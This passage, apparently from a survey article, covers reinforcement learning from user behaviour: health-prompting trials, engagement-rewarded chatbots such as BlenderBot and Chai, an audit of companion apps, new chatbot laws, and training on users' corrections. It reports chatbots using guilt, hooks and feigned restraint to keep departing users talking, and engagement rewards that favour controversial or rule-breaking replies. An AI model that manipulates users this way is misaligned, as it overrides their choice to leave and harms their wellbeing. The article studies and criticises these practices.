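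Suppose a participant has averaged 120 seconds of good brushing and received prompts on 60% of recent occasions. With a prompt tonight, she would brush for 140 seconds but press too hard for 10 of them, for a quality score of 130. Without one, her score would be 115. Because she is above both the 111-second and the 50% thresholds, sending the prompt incurs a penalty of 100. This reduces its reward to 30, which is 85 less than the reward for sending nothing. If she had received prompts on only 40% of recent occasions, there would be no penalty, and sending the prompt would earn 15 more than sending nothing.

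The algorithm never sees how the same evening would go both with and without a prompt. It estimates the average difference from many evenings and many people, then turns that estimate into a probability of sending. The probability falls in situations like this one, because few prompts can add 100 seconds to the brushing of someone who already brushes well, and so the penalty for sending one is almost a ban.

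Trella and colleagues simulated different penalties for sending prompts and judged them by brushing quality alone. A penalty of zero did worst in every scenario. However, the simulated people became less responsive at exactly the thresholds that triggered the penalty. The simulations therefore show that the penalty helps if the experts are right about when people tire of prompts, but don't test that assumption.

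### What the algorithm learned in the main trial

The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles, who each took part for 70 days. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 72 of them, because a software fault had spoiled the data of the other seven.

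They asked whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help or had only picked up chance patterns. For each of 16 situations, they re-ran the algorithm 500 times in simulated trials in which a prompt made no difference in that situation, and compared the results with those of the real trial.

The algorithm learned that evening prompts help people who have been brushing poorly, have received few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It also learned that morning prompts don't help people who brush nearly well enough, have received prompts on 45% of occasions and opened the app the day before. Comparisons with simulations supported both findings. The algorithm also seemed to learn that morning prompts help poor brushers who have also received prompts on 45% of occasions but did not open the app. However, the same pattern appeared in simulations where prompts had no such effect,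 so it was probably chance.

The rewards the algorithm learned from included the designers' penalty, so a low estimate for prompts to good brushers may partly reflect that penalty. The paper also doesn't report the trial's main result, whether a prompt improves the next brushing. The algorithm found some real patterns, but we don't know how much better people brushed because of it.

All participants shared a single policy, which adapted to people only through facts such as their recent brushing. In simulations based on the trial data, separate policies for each person did no better, because there was so little data per person. They produced an average brushing quality of 69.4 seconds, compared with 69.7 for the shared policy.

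### What randomisation can and can't attribute

As with app notifications, no sensor can detect whether someone would have brushed without the prompt, but randomisation lets researchers estimate the average effect of prompts. Oralytics was a *micro-randomised trial*, meaning that every decision to send or withhold a prompt was partly random. Researchers can then compare similar occasions with and without a prompt, often for the same person. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that the team deliberately kept the policy random and logged the probability of each choice for later analyses.

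DIAMANTE and REINFORCE randomised people rather than individual prompts. This gives only one comparison per person, but it captures effects that build up over months, including fatigue. Randomising each prompt gives far more comparisons but mostly measures what happens in the next few hours.

Oralytics had a serious timing problem because its prompts often arrived after people had brushed. Prompts were scheduled around the brushing times participants gave at the start, but their actual routines often differed. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and some brushing, and found that the brushing came first in 47.6% of them.

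If the reward covers the whole half-day, a prompt that arrives after someone has brushed gets credit for brushing it could not have caused. Randomisation keeps this from exaggerating the benefit of prompts, because people brush early just as often when no prompt is coming. But including late prompts can hide a real benefit. If a timely prompt adds 20 seconds of brushing and half of all prompts arrive too late, the average effect is only 10 seconds.

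A follow-up trial now under way uses a coin flip to decide whether to send each prompt, and its software learns only when to send it. The software predicts when the person will brush and schedules the prompt earlier if the prediction is less certain. For the first 20 people to finish, Gullapalli and colleagues found that the learned times fell within the three hours before brushing 58.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the times participants had given. Better timing may not lead to better brushing, so the trial compares people who receive the coaching with people who don't. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a planned 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027.

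### Sensors, noise and a goal chosen by someone else

The equipment used to measure behaviour can fail. DIAMANTE lost an average of 20 days of step data per person, often because the app was not open. Phones also count steps only when people carry them, so a text that prompted someone to carry their phone would have earned a reward even if they walked no more than usual. The Oralytics toothbrush uploaded its data only when people docked it. The learning software also crashed twice, affecting more than 20 participants each time, and their apps used previously saved prompt schedules instead. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes another fault that sent some participants blank schedules, which staff noticed only because so few prompts were due.

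Behaviour also varies for many reasons besides a text. The REINFORCE team planned for a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points in pill-taking and found about 30. Since the required sample grows with the square of the standard deviation, the same precision would have required almost six times as many patients. The Oralytics analysis had about 10,000 decisions from 72 people, while Duolingo could learn from 200 million reminders.

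Designers also have to decide what counts as success, and the sensors limit their options. The registry entry for the Oralytics trial, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, describes ideal brushing as two two-minute sessions a day, each covering all four quadrants of the mouth. The reward ignores the quadrants because a pilot study had that information for only about 82% of sessions. Someone who brushes only their front teeth for two minutes can therefore earn a high reward.

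In DIAMANTE, researchers agreed on a step goal with each patient, but the algorithm was designed to maximize steps. Resting a sore knee would have counted as a failure, even if the patient needed to. The reward also didn't reflect how a person with depression might feel on reading "Yesterday, you did not reach your goal".

A later analysis, *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention on Improving Patient-Provider Health Care* (Leng, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2025), examined how patients rated communication with their clinicians, which the algorithm was not rewarded for improving. It compared ratings from 156 DIAMANTE patients before and after the trial, on a scale from 25 to 100. Relative to the control group, ratings in the adaptive group fell by 6.3 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 13.8 to a rise of 1.3. This result is compatible with no effect or with a substantial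 decline, and the pandemic makes it harder to interpret. Researchers could also ask patients, once they have lived with the results, whether they were glad to have had the texts.

### Consent and the right to stop

People in these trials had agreed to take part. DIAMANTE participants gave consent in English or Spanish, were told how often messages would come, and could stop them by replying "STOP" or "PARAR". The REINFORCE team asked each patient's endocrinologist for permission before approaching the patient, who then gave written consent. Oralytics participants had to agree to ten weeks of automatic data collection on their brushing at home, according to Syfrah, which republishes trial registrations.

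Consent makes some forms of pressure easier to defend. A patient who has asked for help with taking pills may welcome a blunt text about the dangers of skipping them, even though the same text would be intrusive from a stranger. But an algorithm can't detect from that initial consent when its messages have become unwelcome. Douyin's system loses reward when someone withdraws permission for notifications, whereas DIAMANTE's reward counted only steps, so an irritating text that got people walking would have scored well until they opted out. Patients were protected mainly because people had written the messages in advance and because texting "STOP" always worked. Oralytics added a daily check by staff, who alerted the engineers if anyone was getting too many or too few prompts.

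## Social chatbots trained to keep people talking

The health trials could check whether their messages worked by measuring steps, pills taken or brushing. Social chatbots have no such outside measure, because people use them for the conversation itself, as company or entertainment. In 2023, two research groups therefore tried to improve social chatbots using *engagement*, meaning how much and how often people use a system. One group used records from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook's parent company Meta had opened to the public. The other worked at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Their language models were tiny by 2026 standards, but companies can apply the same engagement labels to much larger ones.

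### BlenderBot: what counts as a good answer?

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million BlenderBot messages from August 2022 to January 2023. They didn't use thumbs-up ratings or any other explicit feedback. Instead, they labelled each message as good (1) or bad (0) according to what the person did next:

- **Replied:** 1 if the person wrote back at all.
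- **Length:** 1 if the person's next message had at least 20 words. Another version required only five.
- **Sentiment and length:** 1 if the next message had at least five words and a language classifier rated it as positive. A looser version also accepted neutral messages.
- **Joy and length:** 1 if the next message had at least five words and another classifier detected joy in it.

Suppose BlenderBot asks someone what they cooked, and they answer, "Lasagne, and my daughter loved it!" The question gets a 1 for "replied" and probably for "joy and length", but a 0 for "length", which requires a reply of at least 20 words. If BlenderBot insults the person's cooking instead and they send a furious 30-word reply, the insult gets a 1 for "replied" and "length" and a 0 for joy.

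These labels exist only after someone has replied, so the researchers trained a classifier for each label to predict it from the conversation so far and the chatbot's next message. BlenderBot generated 20 candidate messages and sent the one the classifier scored highest. This changes what the chatbot sends without changing the model that writes the candidates.

The researchers also tried classifiers that credited each message with everything the person wrote afterwards, or with the number of later turns. These were right less than 60% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, so they were dropped. The immediate reply was easier to predict from a single message than the rest of the conversation was.

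To test the remaining labels, crowdworkers compared the chosen answers with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, with five workers per pair. A language model checked 200 answers of each kind for traits such as unfriendliness, and its results matched the researchers' judgements more than 90% of the time. The "lead" below is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| How the answer was chosen | Lead | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
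|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Replied | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Length (20 words) | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Joy and length | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Crowdworkers rated answers chosen to get a reply no better than ordinary ones, and the chosen answers were apparently more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that the controversial answers may provoke people into responding once more. There was also little room to improve on this label, because its classifier already gave ordinary answers an average score of 0.957 out of 1. Choosing among 20 candidates raised the average to 0.999.

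"Joy and length" won 36.5% of its comparisons, lost 27% and tied the rest. It also cut the number of controversial answers from 34 in 200 to 17. That fall is stronger evidence than the rise from 34 to 49 under "replied". If we treat the answers as independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the fall about one time in a hundred, and one as large as the rise about one time in sixteen.

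Joy is also a flawed reward, because someone who has just described a funeral is unlikely to answer joyfully, however kind the chatbot's response. Pang and colleagues warn that reducing controversial messages could also prevent serious conversations, for example about social injustice. The crowdworkers judged single answers in other people's conversations, and the researchers did not put the new versions back online to test whether users replied more often or more happily.

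### Chai: crediting a response with later messages

Chai could run that kind of test because it had an app with millions of daily users. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, labelled a response as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. In a five-turn conversation, where each turn is a user's message followed by the chatbot's response, the labels are:

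| Chatbot response | User messages still to come | Label if K = 1 | Label if K = 2 | Label if K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When K is 1, this is the same as BlenderBot's "replied" label. A higher K accounts for people who send one more polite message after losing interest. Chai found that K = 2 worked better than K = 1, and that raising K further didn't help.

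Under this rule, the last two responses get a 0 even if the user stopped for an unrelated reason, such as their train arriving. Chai also limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, so the responses just before a user reaches the limit get a 0 too. In a large dataset, these unrelated endings matter little if they affect all kinds of responses equally.

Chai used these labels to train a reward model, which estimated the probability that a response would get a 1. Its largest training set contained 24 million responses, each with the recent conversation. The app then used *best-of-N selection*, in which the chatbot wrote N possible responses, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. Increasing N from four to 16 made conversations about 14% longer but required four times as many responses. Adding one second to the response time shortened conversations by 3%.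 Chai kept N at four for most of its tests.

The company compared chatbots with and without a reward model in A/B tests. To measure conversation length, it followed randomly assigned users for at least 12 hours, and for longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 conversations. To measure retention, it split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and recorded who came back over the next 30 days.

Irvine and colleagues report that their approach made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%. The largest increase in length among the individual results they describe is about 54%, partly from switching to a different chatbot. The retention increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would make it 13.

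### Longer conversations did not bring the most people back

Chai's app has a button that replaces a response with a new one. The company treated pressing it as a sign of dissatisfaction. It ran a 30-day test of three reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would keep the response, and the third whether the user would do both.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
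|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't replace the response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the gap between the first and last rows is large. Even a company that only wants users to return should therefore be wary of using conversation length as its reward.

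The length measure also left out the heaviest use. Chai counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones made the average unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of its 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2%, or about 6,400, had more than 500, and roughly 500 had more than 5,000. If the reward model lengthened a conversation from 90 messages to 600, the average would no longer include it.

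Irvine and colleagues did not report how the reward model changed the content of the responses, so we can't tell whether Chai's chatbot became more controversial, as BlenderBot seemed to. They also didn't measure users' loneliness, mood or sleep, or ask whether people had stayed longer than they wanted to. People may have come back because the chatbot was better company or because they found it harder to stay away. The researchers planned to repeatedly retrain both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

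### What companion apps do when someone says goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They simulated users by having the language model GPT-4o write four messages in each conversation, then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app and checked the replies for six kinds of manipulation, including appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and ignoring the farewell.

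| App | Manipulative answers to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a mental wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, was included as a contrast.

The researchers then tested these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, different participants read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

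| Chatbot's answer to the farewell | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hook: it wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Guilt: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Restraint: it "grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |

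The hook kept people longest, and they didn't seem to stay for enjoyment. In a follow-up experiment with 15-minute conversations, it raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment was 57 with the hook and 58 without it. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative answer. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite. One person who had been told not to go suggested talking again after 8 p.m.

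The study paid these participants and told them when to say goodbye, so they had not chosen to leave. Someone who needs to sleep or pick up a child may be harder to delay. But random assignment gives good evidence that the wording of the answer caused the difference in how long people stayed.

### Did training on engagement cause this?

The audit shows that the apps sent manipulative answers, but De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the cause was training for engagement, instructions from the developers, or a side effect of fine-tuning. For example, Chai's 2023 chatbot had been fine-tuned on novels, where characters often beg each other to stay. A model could learn such lines from fiction without anyone rewarding it for keeping users online.

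The ranking of the apps doesn't settle the question either. Chai had published a method for training on engagement, yet of the five apps that gave manipulative answers, it gave them least often. Its system may have changed between 2023 and the audit, and the other companies may have used similar methods without publishing them. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid these answers, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

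Chai's 2023 label could reward a chatbot for delaying a user's goodbye. Suppose a user writes that they are going to bed. If the chatbot wishes them goodnight and they leave, its response gets a 0. If it uses a hook, such as saying it has one more thing to tell them, they may write "What is it?" and then "OK, goodnight". Those are two further messages, so with K at 2 the response gets a 1. In the experiment, the hook brought an average of 3.60 further messages, compared with 0.23 for a neutral goodbye. A reward model trained on enough such conversations could learn to prefer hooks even if nobody at the company wanted them.

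Rewarding retention instead of length might discourage guilt and restraint, since both made people more inclined to stop using the app. It would probably not discourage the hook, which had no significant effect on that intention. But the participants rated a fictional app after one short exchange, and people may react differently after weeks of hooks. The audit also used no real users, so it could not show whether apps single out susceptible people, as some chatbots have learned to do in training with simulated users.

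### Does staying show that people value the conversation?

Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot's purpose is to engage and entertain, and that people who find its responses captivating will talk for longer and come back. Hired raters are expensive and their judgements are subjective, whereas behavioural data come from the people the chatbot is meant for. Pang and colleagues also treat continued conversation as a proxy for satisfaction, although they call their labels coarse.

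This argument has some merit. People have other things to do with their time, so choosing to spend an evening with a chatbot is some evidence that they value it. An outsider who calls that evening wasted may have different tastes. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions can reduce loneliness. Retention is also better evidence than conversation length, because someone who returns a week later has had time to think about whether they want to.

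The main objection to treating engagement as evidence of value is that a chatbot can change people's reasons for staying. Time spent is good evidence when people stay because they like the conversation, but in the farewell experiments they also stayed out of curiosity, anger or politeness. Return visits have a similar weakness, because people return to things they depend on as well as things they enjoy. The argument is therefore most convincing for a chatbot that has not been trained on engagement, and weakens as a chatbot learns through training to hold people's attention in ways that have little to do with enjoyment.

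Companies could remove part of this problem by not rewarding anything that happens after a goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. If the label ignored messages sent after the farewell, the chatbot would get no reward for a hook that kept the user talking. This would not help people who leave without saying goodbye, or stop a chatbot from discouraging people from saying it.

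### Rules against designing for dependence

China's rules on AI services that offer ongoing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not design these services to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct them by continuing the interaction, which seems to rule out using either hooks or guilt to keep them talking. Users who show signs of dependence must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

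The rules also require companies to get separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, unless another law allows it. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

In the United States, 15 states had signed chatbot-specific laws by 16 July 2026, according to Local News 8's *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots* (2026). The early laws mostly required warnings and help for users at risk of suicide. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires the chatbots to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It lacks Washington's and Oregon's stronger restrictions on manipulative ways of keeping people engaged, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate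 AI Companions* (2026).

*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes the Washington and Oregon laws as a new generation that also regulates design. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's law requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) requires "reasonable measures" against techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Its examples include excessive praise and feigned loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the minor wants to end a conversation. The final law kept this requirement, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

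New York's new law takes effect on the same day. The features it bans for minors include flattery, emotional appeals, and driving engagement in ways that override a system's safety guardrails, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). Some of these terms are vague, and Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports concerns that this could make the law hard to enforce.

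The restrictions on engagement techniques in Washington, Oregon and New York protect only minors. Washington's bill also regulates what a chatbot does rather than the reward used to train it, so a company could keep using conversation length as a reward if it took reasonable steps to stop the banned techniques from reaching minors. A hook such as "one more thing" might still be allowed, even with minors, because it doesn't feign distress.

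## Learning from users' corrections in chat logs

The labels for BlenderBot and Chai recorded whether people kept writing and, in some versions, how cheerful they sounded, but not what they asked for. If someone asks for a 2,000-word essay and then writes "i said 2000 + word", the second message shows what was wrong with the answer and how to fix it. Researchers have tried to turn such corrections into training data using two public collections of conversations. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people test and compare chatbots.

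### What people write after an answer

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, describe a method from Meta called RLHI, short for reinforcement learning from human interaction. They first had GPT-4o sort user messages from WildChat:

| Kind of message | Share of user messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% | "What is the difference between Hinduism and Buddhism?" |
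| New request | 40.40% | "teach me speak english", after a question about dating |
| Asks again, with feedback | 26.51% | "give me 20 more make them creative" |
| Asks again, without feedback | 4.77% | "give me 20 more" |
| Praise | 1.25% | "Thank you" |

Praise is rare because satisfied people often leave. Feedback becomes more common as conversations go on. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages repeat a request and add feedback.

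These shares depend on the categories used. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) sorted follow-ups into new requests (36.4%), messages with concrete feedback (30.5%), and messages that refer back to the conversation without giving concrete feedback (33.1%), such as "And does George like it too?" Jin and colleagues' scheme has no category for that question, so a classifier must label it as either a new request or a second attempt at the old one.

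In one of their examples of "asks again, with feedback", someone inventing a fictional world asks what wearing a hood means there, and then how different social classes see it. The second question looks more like curiosity than a complaint, so the label seems doubtful. The classifier received only the user's first request and the later message, without the chatbot's answer, so it could not check whether the answer had fallen short.

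Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, had already divided negative feedback more finely, into four types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to correct it, and asking for clarification. Later studies built on these types.

### From a correction to a preference pair

In RLHI's first method, a model rewrites the answer the user corrected. In the essay example, Meta's small language model Llama-3.1-8B receives the request, the short essay and the complaint, and writes a longer essay. The two essays form a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as better. The pair is matched with the original request, so the model learns to write the kind of essay this user wanted without needing the complaint first.

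To avoid training on OpenAI's output, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama write new answers to them. A complaint about ChatGPT's essay is therefore attached to Llama's essay, which may not have the same fault.

The training method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), learns from pairs by making this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better) ÷ π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) ÷ π₀(worse))])

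Here π(better) is the probability the model in training gives the rewritten answer, and π₀(better) is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the model has to move from the frozen copy to reduce the loss by a given amount. The loss falls when the ratio π(better)/π₀(better) rises relative to the same ratio for the worse answer. In RLHI, all these probabilities also depend on a short summary of the user's preferences.

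At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the long essay four times as probable as it was and the short one half as probable. The difference in brackets is log 4 − log 0.5 = 2.08. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.208), or about 0.59.

A newer method needs no rewritten answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a YES or NO answer on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies "I said YES or NO only." For each word of the answer, the method calculates

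log P(word, given the request and the complaint) − log P(word, given the request alone)

If the complaint makes "water" much less probable, the difference is negative, and training makes the model less likely to write that word. The probability of "YES" should stay about the same, so training has little effect on it. Both methods use stored logs, whereas the personal agent OpenClaw-RL learns live from each reply.

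### Ranking answers with a profile of the user

Many requests get no follow-up, so there is no correction to learn from. For these requests, RLHI's second method uses a language model to infer a profile of up to five preferences from the user's past messages. One user might like statistics and concrete evidence. Llama then generates 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using the profile. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.

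The user never sees either answer. The first method learns from what a person wrote about a particular request, while the second learns from a model's prediction of what that person would like.

### What the training achieved

Jin and colleagues tested the models on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model simulated the user and chose between each new answer and ChatGPT's original one. The researchers also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers to standard instructions. The figures below are win rates, corrected for length on AlpacaEval.

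| Training | Simulated WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the correction | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Answers rewritten using the correction | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without a profile | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with a profile | 51.3% | 77.9% |

User profiles added little to the paper's most striking result, 77.9%, since the same training without them reached 77.0%. The corrections added 5.7 points with simulated users but only 0.5 on AlpacaEval, so they seem to have taught the model more about what these particular users wanted than about how to write better answers in general. Ten human judges preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. The judges didn't compare these models with the versions that lacked corrections or profiles, so we can't tell from their votes what the user data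 contributed.

Jin and colleagues had no logs of people correcting difficult reasoning, so they simulated the corrections. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user then pointed to the first bad step, for example by saying "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". After training on solutions rewritten using these hints, Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, including gains on science questions. But the simulated users always pointed to a step that a human had marked as wrong, and real users are less reliable. The paper gives no result for training on solutions rewritten without the hints, so we can't tell how much the hints mattered.

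Filtering had the largest effect. The researchers discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original answer, as well as pairs that seemed to come from unclear requests. With filtering, the rewriting method gained 23.4 points with simulated users and 17.7 on standard tests, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without it. The corrections therefore helped mainly when the reward model scored the result well. Filtering removes bad advice, but it can also remove a correction that the user meant if the reward model gives the rewrite a low score.

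### Where corrections made models worse

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got more mixed results. They collected 20,000 conversations containing a complaint and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, answer each request again. In one version, it received only the request. In another, it also received the failed answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers, and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the results with WildChat data:

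| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training with the users' complaints produced the best scores on MT-Bench, the easier test, but the lowest scores of any trained models on WildBench, the harder one. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below what it had been before training. With LMSYS data, using the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, and it improved the MT-Bench score for Vicuna but not for Mistral.

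Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess what users leave unsaid makes it follow clear instructions less closely. This fits how the training data is built, because if the essay correction is paired with the original request, the model may learn to write more than 2,000 words for people who wanted exactly 2,000. Scores from a reward model provide similar evidence. The reward model scored the answer based on the complaint above the fresh answer just 9% of the time when it received only the original WildChat request, and only 44% of the time when it also received the complaint.

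Some of the noise comes from errors in detecting feedback. GPT-4o-mini matched human labels only 55% of the time when it classified follow-ups in whole conversations as praise, complaint or neither.

The user's own request can also be at fault. Liu and colleagues scored requests on seven qualities, such as being specific, and averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Requests | LMSYS | WildChat |
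|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Followed by a complaint | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Followed by praise | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On LMSYS, poor requests may explain some of the complaints, but on WildChat there is almost no difference. Refusals explain little on either site, since they made up less than 3% of answers. Praised requests on LMSYS scored low because many of these users were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules, and they praised it when it complied. A system that simply rewarded praise would train the chatbot to break those rules more often.

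The two papers' findings are more consistent than their main results suggest. Liu and colleagues didn't filter their rewrites with a reward model, and RLHI also gained little without filtering. Liu and colleagues also trained their models to imitate the preferred answer, which Jin and colleagues found worked less well than learning from both answers in a pair.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tries to reduce the noise by splitting each message into parts. Suppose someone writes, "The date is wrong, and keep it short, I'm on my phone." The date correction should apply to everyone, but the request for brevity only in some situations. Training on a rewrite that treats both parts alike would teach the model to be brief even with people at a desk.

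### Failure, curiosity or a new need

All these methods treat a follow-up as a sign that the answer fell short. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) checked this in *MonitrLLM* by asking students how their ChatGPT conversations had turned out. Of the 194 conversations analysed, 30% of those with follow-ups had failed, compared with 12% of those without. A follow-up is therefore some evidence of failure, but 70% of the conversations with follow-ups had not failed. Students sent follow-ups in 80% of their coding conversations, where working in several steps is normal.

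The wording of a user's follow-up helps only a little in detecting dissatisfaction with the previous answer. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which users had marked the answers that disappointed them. Detectors based on users' messages scored at most about 33% on a measure where guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the follow-up alone and about 20% when it also received the chatbot's answer, apparently because it mistook ordinary changes of topic for annoyance. One dissatisfied user wrote only "5 more", while in a smaller Japanese set, a user who began a reply with "No" and repeated the request was not dissatisfied.

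Another approach is to look at the kind of answer people were reacting to. *IEvoAgent* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 214,111 turns from WildChat and LMSYS with one of 12 types of answer and one of eight types of reaction. On LMSYS, users continued neutrally after 73% of answers without an error and asked for clarification after 47% of unclear answers. The patterns were similar on WildChat. But the model was instructed to use the user's next message when judging the answer, so the labelling method itself creates part of the link between answers and reactions.

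Cai and colleagues use these frequencies to estimate a reward before the user has reacted:

expected reward = sum over reactions of (probability of the reaction after this type of answer × value of that pair)

The researchers set the reward values by hand. A good answer followed by praise is worth 1, and a factual error that the user corrects is worth −0.9. With the LMSYS frequencies, the expected reward is about 0.42 for an answer without errors and −0.50 for one with a factual error. If a draft scores too low, the system rewrites its instructions and tries again. In a study with 24 people, the system scored 3.96 out of 5 for satisfaction, versus 3.54 for a version without the feedback signal, but it took an average of 23 seconds to answer.

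Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, tried to predict user satisfaction from the course of a conversation. Their software turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how much the chatbot repeats itself, how far the conversation drifts from the user's goal, and how long the pauses are. The data came from about 2,100 conversations rated by paid participants. When tested on people whose ratings it had not learned from, the software picked the better-rated of two conversations 68% of the time. A language model that read the full text was right 70% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 80%.

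The signs of success varied by task. Longer conversations got lower ratings overall and in troubleshooting, but in brainstorming, length had no clear effect on ratings. A rule that treats every extra message as a failure would therefore penalize a chatbot for helping someone explore ideas. Gooding and Grefenstette did not train a chatbot on their score. A chatbot rewarded for avoiding repetition might learn to reword a useless answer instead of improving it.

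### Who corrects the chatbot and who stays silent

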